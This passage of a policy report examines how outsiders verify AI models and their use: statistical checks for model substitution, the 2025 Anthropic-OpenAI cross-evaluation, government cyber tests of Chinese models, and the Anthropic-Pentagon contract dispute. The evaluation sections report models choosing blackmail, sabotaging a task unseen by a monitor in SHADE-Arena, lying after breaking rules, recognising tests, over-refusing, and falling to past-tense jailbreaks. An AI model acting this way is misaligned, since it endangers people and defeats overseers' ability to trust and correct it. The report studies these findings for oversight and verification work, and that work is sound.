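A tester that downloads the weights knows which model it has, but can still run it badly. CAISI guarded against this by reproducing, on its own servers, some of the scores Z.ai had published for GLM-5.2. It also ran a compressed version of the model, because Z.ai seems to serve the same version to its customers. But CAISI sent no requests to Z.ai's or DeepSeek's services, and it warns that tests there could give different results, particularly on security and safeguards.

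A tester that can reach a model only through an interface has to consider whether the system answering is the one it means to test. A company might run a compressed version of the model to save money or add instructions that the customer never sees. It could even recognise the tester's account and send the tester's requests to a better-behaved model.

Irena Gao and colleagues proposed a statistical test for this problem in 2024. The tester needs a trusted copy of the model, usually from published weights. The tester sends the same prompts to the copy and the interface, and collects several answers to each because a model picks its words partly at random. The tester then calculates how likely a difference as large as the observed one would be if both sets of answers came from the same model.

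Suppose the tester asks the trusted copy and the interface to name a fruit ten times each. The copy answers "apple" eight times and "pear" twice, while the interface answers "apple" twice and "pear" eight times. The tester measures similarity as the probability that two randomly drawn answers match. For two answers drawn with replacement from the copy's set, this is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and it is the same for the interface's set. For one answer from each set, it is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The distance between the sets is the sum of the two within-set probabilities minus twice the between-set probability, or 0.68 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.32 = 0.72. It would be zero if the two sets had the same proportions.

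The tester then mixes all twenty answers, deals them at random into two groups of ten, and measures the distance again. Over many repeats, only about 2.3% of the deals give a distance of 0.72 or more, so the tester can reasonably conclude that the sources differ. With only five answers from each source in the same proportions, about 21% of deals would give a distance at least that large, which is weak evidence of a difference. Long answers almost never match exactly, so the tester needs a measure of partial similarity, such as the number of positions at which two answers have the same character.

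The tester cannot determine from this test why two sources differ. The cause may be a different model, a hidden instruction, or a setting that makes the answers more varied. Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model, so they can check whether its answers have changed since last month, but they cannot confirm that it was the model the company named in the first place. A match also applies only to the requests the tester sent, so it does not rule out special treatment of the tester's account. Hardware attestation, a signed report from a chip about the software it is running, could help rule that out.

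### The 2025 exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies can test closed models more thoroughly if the developer helps. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both also ran the tests on their own models for comparison.

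Each company used the other's public developer interface, so neither received weights or internal logs. They made one important concession by relaxing some of the external safety filters on their interfaces so that the filters would not block the tests. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that they studied the underlying models, and that many of their findings would not carry over to ChatGPT, which may have extra instructions and filters.

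Anthropic put most of its effort into an auditing agent, a version of Claude Opus 4 that complies with any request. The agent played the user in thousands of long conversations, starting from 250 scenarios. Another copy of Opus 4 scored the conversations, usually without being told which model had taken part. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied with clearly harmful requests more readily than the researchers had expected. They gave detailed advice on making drugs and bombs and on planning terrorist attacks, and in most cases a simple request was enough.

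OpenAI's o3 did much better, and Bowman and colleagues judged it comparable to or better than Anthropic's best public models on most of the tests. It was somewhat overcautious, refusing harmless requests in about 4% of conversations, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. It was also the only model that did not have a problem with sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. Bowman and colleagues rate o4-mini as well aligned as Anthropic's models or better in the paper's summary, but they later group it with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse on many measures, including misuse.

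Anthropic also placed models in fictional situations where they could choose to blackmail someone. In a version modified for OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 chose blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. In another test, SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful one at the same time without a monitoring model noticing the harmful one. Anthropic's models succeeded at this sabotage considerably more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues think most of the difference came from how well the models could use the test's tools.

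OpenAI (2025) first tested whether models obey their developer's instructions when a user tries to override them. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all had perfect scores for protecting a secret password. OpenAI then tried to jailbreak the models with 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but after reading the answers, staff concluded that most of this gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. The grader sometimes counted a polite, nuanced refusal as a failure, and did so more often with Anthropic's models.

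Some failures were real. Both Claude models were most vulnerable to harmful requests rephrased as questions about the past, and OpenAI's models also answered some of them. When asked how restaurant owners had deceived health inspectors in the past, for example, o4-mini gave detailed instructions for forging temperature logs and tampering with meters.

The two companies' models differed most clearly on factual questions. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in OpenAI's tests for false claims. On questions about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also made more false claims. OpenAI had turned off web browsing to make the tests hard, and all the models did extremely well on such questions when they could browse.

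OpenAI also worked with Apollo Research on 13 simulated tasks that tempted a model to break a rule and then lie about it, and ran each task 100 times. On average, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least often, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had almost the same rates overall.

These results are much stronger evidence that a behaviour can occur than that one company's models are safer. In many of its tests, Anthropic passed tool commands to the models as plain text, a format it had built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with this format in about 6% of all conversations. Anthropic also could not use tests that depend on a model's private reasoning. OpenAI's tests were biased against its own models, because its staff had developed almost all of the scheming tasks by looking for failures in OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. The tasks may therefore have missed weaknesses peculiar to Claude.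 Both companies warned readers against precise comparisons, but a transcript in which GPT-4.1 helps to plan an attack is informative regardless of how Claude would have performed.

Anthropic and OpenAI exchanged results before publication to avoid major misunderstandings. Both published unflattering findings about their own models, which makes the exercise more credible. Neither publication describes an obligation to fix what the other company found. OpenAI replied that the findings broadly matched its existing priorities and that GPT-5, released in August, was better on misuse and sycophancy. Anthropic reported significant progress on misuse in Opus 4.1, which it tested after the exchange. The exchange may have contributed little to these improvements, since both companies were already working on the problems.

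Bowman and colleagues expected exchanges like this to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and each side has to learn to use unfamiliar models. They suggested publishing the tests instead, so that other developers and outside evaluators can run them as they see fit. OpenAI found the tests fairly straightforward to run but wanted more standard tools, and thought bodies such as CAISI and UK AISI could be especially useful in providing them.

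### Joint tests by national institutes

CAISI and UK AISI have worked together for some time. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reports that the two jointly tested a model before its release when CAISI was still called the U.S. AI Safety Institute. NIST also reports that an international network on AI measurement has published a list of key practices and open questions.

UK AISI and CAISI's joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows what each institute can contribute. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their first results on 23 July. According to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they could run only a small selection of tests because of how the model was hosted. UK AISI had promised to run its own full comparison of Kimi K3 once the weights were public.

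The two tests were The Last Ones, from UK AISI's collection, and ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that CAISI had already adapted for GLM-5.2. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets in turning each one into a working attack. The assessment does not specify which institute ran which test.

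Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, so those models' scores do not show what an ordinary customer could get from them.

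The joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, while CAISI had reported 21.4% earlier the same month. The difference is small and does not affect the ranking, but it is larger than CAISI's margin of error, even though the model and benchmark were nominally the same. Small changes in how testers set up an agent, or in how much computing power they let it use, could easily produce this gap. A government that wanted to attach legal consequences to a particular score would need to specify these details in advance.

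China's public reply concerned a different American accusation, that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University, records that the Chinese government flatly denied this and argued that distillation is common in both countries. The denial does not affect the test results, which measure the model's ability to attack a network regardless of how Moonshot trained it.

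Institutes that test foreign closed models depend on access that the developer or its government can withdraw. In June 2026 the United States suspended foreign access to Anthropic's models. UK AISI used Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6 as reference models in the comparison it published the next month, but it did not say when it had tested them, so it is unclear from the comparison whether the suspension interrupted British testing. A developer cannot withdraw open weights that a tester has already downloaded.

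### What testers cannot reach

All of these tests covered only models that the tester could access. The 2025 exchange covered OpenAI's public models up to early July, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August. Anthropic was therefore testing models that OpenAI was about to replace, and learned nothing from the exchange about how OpenAI's own staff were using newer ones. Embedded evaluators are one response to this problem.

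The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use is hard to track. One group of its recommendations, headed "Know What Is Running", addresses this problem. CAISI can test the same weights an American company has downloaded, but the company may have retrained its copy, removed the refusals or connected it to sensitive systems. The committee also warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss.

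Models' ability to recognise tests may be one cause. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that a research laboratory had found Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to nearly matching American models within a few months. In one case, V4 Pro's reasoning included a remark that the scenario was probably fictional. Testers who hold the weights can at least read this reasoning, which Anthropic could not do with OpenAI's models in 2025.

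A test also does not show why the developer released the model. CAISI noted that Z.ai had published no benchmark results for GLM-5.2 on cyber ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. Z.ai may never have run such tests, or may have run them, disliked the results and released the model anyway. CAISI could measure how readily GLM-5.2 helps to build an attack, but it would need access to Z.ai's records or staff to find out whether anyone there knew this before the release.

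## How a supplier can check a government customer's use of its model

A supplier that sells a model to a government doesn't need to test it from outside, because it trained the model and knows how it behaves. But it lacks information about how the customer uses the model, including who sends the requests, for what purpose, and what happens after the model answers. How much of this the supplier can see depends mainly on whose computers run the model.

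### Where the model runs and who can read the logs

If the supplier runs the model in its own cloud, every request passes through machines it controls, so it can keep logs, filter requests and cut off the service. But its staff may not be allowed to read the logs. The supplier may have agreed in its contract that nobody will read the customer's content. If the requests are classified, only employees with security clearances can read them, and those employees cannot tell uncleared colleagues what they saw.

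A supplier sees much less of how its model is used when the model runs on a partner's platform inside a classified network. Anthropic's Claude reached American users on classified networks through Amazon's Top Secret Cloud and Palantir's software, according to Albergotti's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (2026). Since March 2025 the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) has used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes, from evidence the government did not dispute, a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything. Anthropic cannot read the scores or the prompts. The logs presumably stay with the department or its contractors.

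Anthropic also cannot alter Claude Gov or shut it down once it is deployed. It can only offer a new model, which the department and the cloud companies test before approving it. Anthropic's usage policy for the department is therefore a contract term that it has no technical means to enforce.

Palantir can see more than Anthropic because it builds the applications that call Claude. People at Palantir told Albergotti that language models usually make up 10–20% of such an application. Even a supplier that could read every prompt would therefore see only part of what the customer was doing. It might find a request to summarise twenty reports about a building, for example, but not learn why anyone was interested in the building.

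If the model runs on the customer's own machines, the customer holds the logs and the supplier sees only what the customer chooses to send. In May 2025, when answering questions about the Israeli military, Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

A supplier without logs can still learn something from complaints. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic heard about the problem and worked with its partners and the government to fix it. But customers complain about requests the model refuses, so complaints don't reveal the disputed requests it carries out.

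### The question about the Caracas raid

In January 2026, American forces raided Caracas and captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* cites two sources who said the military used Claude both to prepare for the raid and during it, but Axios could not establish what Claude did. Albergotti reported that Claude appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid, though he thinks it played no meaningful role. Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon confirmed that the military had used Claude.

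SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that an Anthropic employee asked a counterpart at Palantir after the raid how the military had deployed the model. A senior defence official told Albergotti that the raid came up at one of the two companies' regular check-ins, where a senior Palantir executive gathered that Anthropic disapproved. According to the official, the executive was alarmed that Anthropic might resist the use of its technology in a military operation, and told the Pentagon. A Pentagon official gave Fox News a similar account.

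Anthropic called Albergotti's account of the exchange false. A spokesperson told Fox News that the company had not discussed Claude's use in specific operations with the department, or with industry partners "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". That exception could cover a conversation that Anthropic considered technical but Palantir took as an objection.

The later court case didn't settle what anyone said. Emil Michael, the under secretary of war who negotiated with Anthropic, declared in March that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use of the technology in an operation. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's evidence didn't show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the task or the task's legality or morality. Michael identified no step that Anthropic had taken to stop the use.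 Nobody disputed that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told the department that Anthropic had no objection, and that he had done so before the department acted against the company.

In February, a source told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had complied with its usage policy in every case. This is hard to reconcile with the court evidence that Anthropic could not see prompts or risk scores. Anthropic may have relied on assurances from its partners, since its spokesperson said it worked closely with them to ensure compliance. If so, the reliability of those assurances depended on how much the partners knew and how candid they were.

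The arrangement also made it awkward for Anthropic to ask questions. Palantir was the natural party to ask, because the usage policy bound the companies that supplied the platforms. But Palantir depends on the Pentagon for a great deal of business and, according to Albergotti, makes it a principle not to control how the government uses its products. It had good commercial reasons to report a worrying question to the Pentagon.

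### How the contract broke down

The dispute over terms began before the raid, in autumn 2025, when the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its new AI platform, and asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that existing surveillance law does not account for what AI makes possible, and that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably.

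On 9 January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered that every departmental contract for AI services permit any lawful use. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

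The next day, Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In formal designations dated 3 March, the department named Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Such risks normally involve sabotage or compromised equipment. The department's chief information officer gave it 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

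The question to Palantir seems to have worsened the dispute, but the evidence does not show that it was the only cause. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael gave four reasons why Anthropic had become a greater risk: its insistence on restrictive terms, its alleged demand to approve operational decisions, its hostile statements to the press and, last, the questioning, which he said had "further compounded" the problem.

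Others have ranked the causes differently. In February, Pentagon officials told Fox News that the restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons were not the main issue in the dispute. The California court later concluded that the government had mainly wanted to punish Anthropic for its public criticism, while the federal appeals court in Washington found that the government had acted because Anthropic refused to accept "all lawful uses".

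### Two rulings on Anthropic's control over Claude

Anthropic won the California case on 27 August. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against the company for protected speech, had denied it a chance to respond, and had broken the law it relied on, which concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. By then the government had backed away from its original argument that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. Lin stressed that the department could choose its own suppliers. Anthropic had never contested this, as its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) in the other case makes clear.

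The other case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), and Anthropic lost it on 25 September. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The judges disagreed about the meaning of "manipulate" in FASCSA, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse some tasks counts as manipulation whatever the motive. Katsas accepted that the company had "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Henderson thought that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the hostile acts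 listed beside it. She warned that otherwise the government could designate any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked, even lawful ones applied in good faith.

The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

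National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that this reasoning could cover a software company that can push updates or cut off a customer for not paying. A supplier that runs filters on a government's requests has at least as much power to interfere, so the filters that would help it check the government's conduct could be grounds for excluding the supplier.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse thought a rehearing likely because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels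 Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Such petitions usually fail, although Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer think this one has a better chance than most. Unless the ruling changes, the department can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it. The ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified use on 27 February, the day Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions like those a "social credit" system makes. The contract nonetheless permits use for "all lawful purposes".

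OpenAI relies on its control of the deployment to reconcile the two. The model runs only in the cloud, never on devices in the field, and OpenAI runs the safety stack, including classifiers it can update. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the model, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI claims this will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits, and says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms.

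This should give OpenAI considerably more evidence than Anthropic had. A classifier can flag a request to compile profiles of American citizens, and a cleared researcher may be able to investigate it. But several of the published terms depend on facts that prompt logs would not contain. For example, the contract bars using the model to direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or departmental policy requires human control. It also bars "intentional" domestic surveillance, so a reviewer would have to know what the user meant to do.

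The difficulty is greatest when a use is lawful but disputed, or when people disagree about whether it is lawful. The table compares what each supplier might learn in three hypothetical cases, assuming that OpenAI's cleared staff can read the requests.

| Hypothetical use | What OpenAI might see | What Anthropic might see through Claude Gov | What the logs would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts use the model during a raid that critics call illegal | Requests for analysis, perhaps without the name of the operation | Nothing, unless a partner or the press reveals it | Whether the raid was lawful |
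| Officials search purchased location data that includes Americans | Requests involving bulk personal data | Nothing directly | Whether they meant to track Americans |
| The model ranks targets and an officer approves each one within seconds | The ranked list | Nothing directly | Whether the officer's check was adequate human control |

OpenAI argues that its model could not power fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a copy of the model on the device. This is fairly convincing for a drone that has to work without a connection, but less so for targeting software in a data centre, where a person might approve the model's choices too quickly to check them properly.

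Outsiders can confirm very little of this, because OpenAI has published only excerpts of the contract. The excerpts do not give OpenAI a right to inspect the department's records or specify which logs OpenAI keeps and whether its cleared staff may report a breach to the company's executives. OpenAI says the contract applies the relevant laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes could not loosen the limits. But the published text specifies a dated version of only one of them, a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. The full contract may well settle these points.

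On 2 March, OpenAI announced additional language that bars deliberate tracking of Americans, including through commercially acquired personal data. It also reported the department's assurance that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The new language was a real improvement, but it gave no one outside the two parties a way to check compliance.

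In an internal memo that the press published in March, Amodei called the agreed safety layer "safety theater". He was writing about a rival that had just won the work his own company was losing, and he probably had not seen the full contract either.

### Microsoft's review of an Israeli unit's use of Azure

Microsoft's experience with the Israeli military in 2025 shows how much a supplier can learn without reading a customer's content. On 6 August the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the intelligence agency Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The recordings came from mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a review nine days later and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to run it.

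The reviewers examined Microsoft's business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages between staff. They did not open the content that the Israeli defence ministry had stored, because of Microsoft's privacy commitments to customers. Even so, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees on 25 September that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of Microsoft's AI services. Microsoft then disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI subscriptions.

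The Guardian's reporting was essential. An earlier review that Microsoft described in May had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Smith acknowledged in September that the Guardian had sources with information Microsoft could not access. Billing records can show that a customer stores an unusual amount of data, but the amount doesn't look suspicious until someone suggests what the data might be.

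Microsoft had two advantages that Anthropic lacked with Claude Gov. It ran the servers, so it had its own records of consumption and could switch services off. Its terms also prohibited mass surveillance of civilians, whether or not Israeli law allowed it. If Microsoft had agreed to allow use for "all lawful purposes", the same evidence might not have justified ending the service.

The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the newspaper's first article, so disabling the subscriptions did not destroy the archive or end the surveillance. Microsoft also continued to provide other services to the ministry, including cybersecurity.

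### The government's case against a supplier's questions

The government has good reasons to worry about a supplier that asks about its operations. Palantir could not have explained how Claude had worked in Caracas without confirming that the military had used it there. The answer might also have revealed which information the planners had and how quickly they could process it. Anthropic was cleared to support classified projects, but a clearance does not entitle its holder to the details of every operation.

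Questions can also make a tool seem unreliable, even if the supplier never acts on them. Military planners told Albergotti they feared losing access to a product in the middle of an operation. He cites reports that Elon Musk cut off Ukraine's access to his Starlink satellite service during an attack. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. A commander could not sensibly depend on such a call in a crisis. The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage restrictions, but Michael's claim would explain why officials took the later question as a warning.

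There is also a constitutional argument that elected leaders, rather than companies, should decide which lawful operations the military carries out. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, criticised the California ruling for giving too little weight to the uncertainty created when an important supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Albergotti compares Anthropic with a fighter-jet maker, which warns the military that the plane becomes unreliable above a certain force but does not demand a guarantee that no pilot will exceed it.

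These arguments are strongest against a supplier that can block an operation under way. Anthropic could not do this with Claude Gov, while OpenAI can update the classifiers that screen the department's requests. The department still accepted OpenAI's arrangement, along with OpenAI's promise to allow all lawful purposes. This suggests that the department objected more to Anthropic claiming a say over lawful uses than to a supplier having technical control. It also suggests that a supplier could get some evidence of how its model is used if it gave up any power to intervene during an operation.

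### Contractual audit rights

An audit right is a clause that entitles a party to examine specified records. Ordinary software licences often contain one so that the supplier can check how many copies a customer has installed. A clause for military AI would have to define much more carefully when the records can be examined, how they are kept secret and who may read them.

Auditing the records on a fixed schedule, such as every six months, would avoid part of the trouble over Caracas, because a routine request would reveal nothing about a particular operation and would not imply disapproval of it. The auditor could be an outsider with the necessary clearances, or the department's own inspector general, who would have easier access but belongs to the organisation under review. The auditor could tell the supplier only whether the department had kept to each limit and how many breaches the audit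 had found.

An auditor checking the use of Claude Gov could start with the risk scores that the monitor already records. The auditor would read a sample of the high-scoring prompts, and a sample of the others in case the monitor had missed something, then ask the users about their purpose and legal authority. Both the supplier's contract with Palantir and Palantir's contract with the department would have to include the right to do this, because Palantir cannot grant access to records that only the department controls.

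The department might object to the work involved. When it excluded Anthropic, it chose a clean break to avoid the delay, expense and uncertainty of reviewing Claude's uses system by system, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that choice. An organisation that would find such a review so burdensome probably has no complete list of where it uses the model, so an auditor would have to begin by making one.

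The clause would also need to specify what happens after a breach or a refusal. A supplier could agree to keep the current model running for a fixed period but withhold the next version until the department had corrected the problem. Ending the service at once would bring back the fear of losing a tool in a crisis. Withholding the next version would put less pressure on the department if it could easily switch to another supplier, and Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many to choose from.

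## Joint boards and resident overseers

An audit clause lets one party inspect the other's records periodically. Some parties have gone further and set up a permanent body, with members or staff from both sides, to review what one of them does. This may be a board that meets before each release, or overseers who work in the reviewed party's offices all year.

A joint board or resident overseer may have any of three powers. The power to see gives access to evidence, such as logs, code or test results. The power to object lets a member demand an explanation or record a disagreement. The power to stop lets the board or overseer block or end an act by refusing consent. These powers are separate, so an overseer may read every record but be unable to halt anything, and a board with a veto may hear about a release only after it has happened.

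### Microsoft and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft builds products on OpenAI's models, so many people first use a new model through a Microsoft launch. The two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release. In a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) says the board's processes began in 2021, before any law or public pledge required them.

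The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one needs a review before its first release or its use in a product. Staff write up how they identified, measured and reduced the risks, and include the results of adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and sometimes of outside evaluations. The board reviews these documents and considers the model's capabilities. Microsoft then does its own safety review of the finished product, where it can add filters and test whether they work.

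This process covers both the model and the deployment, which most outside reviewers do not. But Microsoft's account of it omits who sits on the board, how the board votes, and what happens if the companies disagree, so it is unclear whether OpenAI's members could stop a Microsoft launch.

In 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, disclosed the test two years later in a New York Times article by Roose (2024). Kokotajlo said some OpenAI employees believed that the new Bing contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. He had been told that the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and that it then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

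A Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, he said further research had shown that Bing ran a small test that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. The board had not reviewed the test beforehand, but approved it later. The NZ Herald ran the story before this correction, so its version included only the denial. The reversal suggests that Microsoft could not easily establish which model it had run two years earlier, or that its spokesman had not checked.

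Users had seen signs of the test and could complain about the chatbot's answers, but they couldn't tell from those answers which model was responding. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appeared to have encountered the misbehaving chatbot months before it became notorious elsewhere. Microsoft told Semafor at the time that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020.

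Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* cites a New Yorker investigation, which reported that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway. If so, OpenAI could object, but its objection was not binding. The board's exact status in 2022 is uncertain. Shaw said in his first statement that a "predecessor to the safety board" had approved the GPT-4 technology released in early 2023, although Microsoft had earlier dated the joint board's processes to 2021. A looser committee may have done the work at first, which would help explain how Microsoft bypassed it, but this is a guess.

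The test probably did little harm. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified about it in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said the model did not present a huge risk, but OpenAI needed to set strong precedents and know that people were reliably following its safety processes, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Her point seems right to me as a principle for designing a board, since a board that overlooks a breach when the stakes are low has less authority when the stakes are high.

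OpenAI's own directors also had trouble learning what the joint board had decided. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes a meeting in winter 2022 at which Sam Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later found that it had approved only one. Altman also had not told the directors about the India test. According to TechCrunch, the test was one of the red flags that led them to dismiss him briefly in 2023.

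The episode is also some evidence in the joint board's favour. The board had evidently not approved everything put to it, and Toner could check Altman's claim because there was a board decision to look up. But a director who relied on the chief executive's summary would have been misled.

### The panel that would verify AGI

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to an independent expert panel with a much narrower task. It would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches or surpasses people at a wide range of tasks.

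The declaration mattered because the companies had tied money and legal rights to it. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license it only "pre-AGI" technology. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is too vague to settle a commercial dispute. A 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI instead as systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits for OpenAI's earliest investors. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces these changes. Even the financial definition required judgement, because an accountant cannot tell from past accounts how much profit a system could generate.

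Before the expert panel was created, OpenAI alone decided whether it had reached AGI (Edwards, 2025, *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement*). Microsoft had reason to want someone else involved. Under the October terms (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which included models meant only for research or internal deployment, upon that verification or after 2030, whichever came first. An early declaration could therefore have saved OpenAI a great deal of money and ended Microsoft's rights to those models.

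Microsoft also had other protections. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI, and it owned roughly 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $135 billion. The panel mainly protected Microsoft's revenue share and research rights.

Under the published terms, the panel would act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it could not have investigated a powerful model that OpenAI preferred not to call AGI. It could have blocked the declaration's effects on the contract, but it would have had no say over whether a model was safe or whether OpenAI could release it.

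The companies did not announce who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or how they defined AGI, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*. Altman said that week that aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 was more useful than trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI, as quoted in *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. He had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August, according to The Decoder. An expert panel would have struggled to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI when Altman himself found the term so hard to define.

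The provision seems to have lasted only six months. A joint statement published by OpenAI (2026) on 27 February 2026 confirmed that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. The companies amended the agreement again on 27 April. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would now share revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence to models and products through 2032, but lost its exclusivity.

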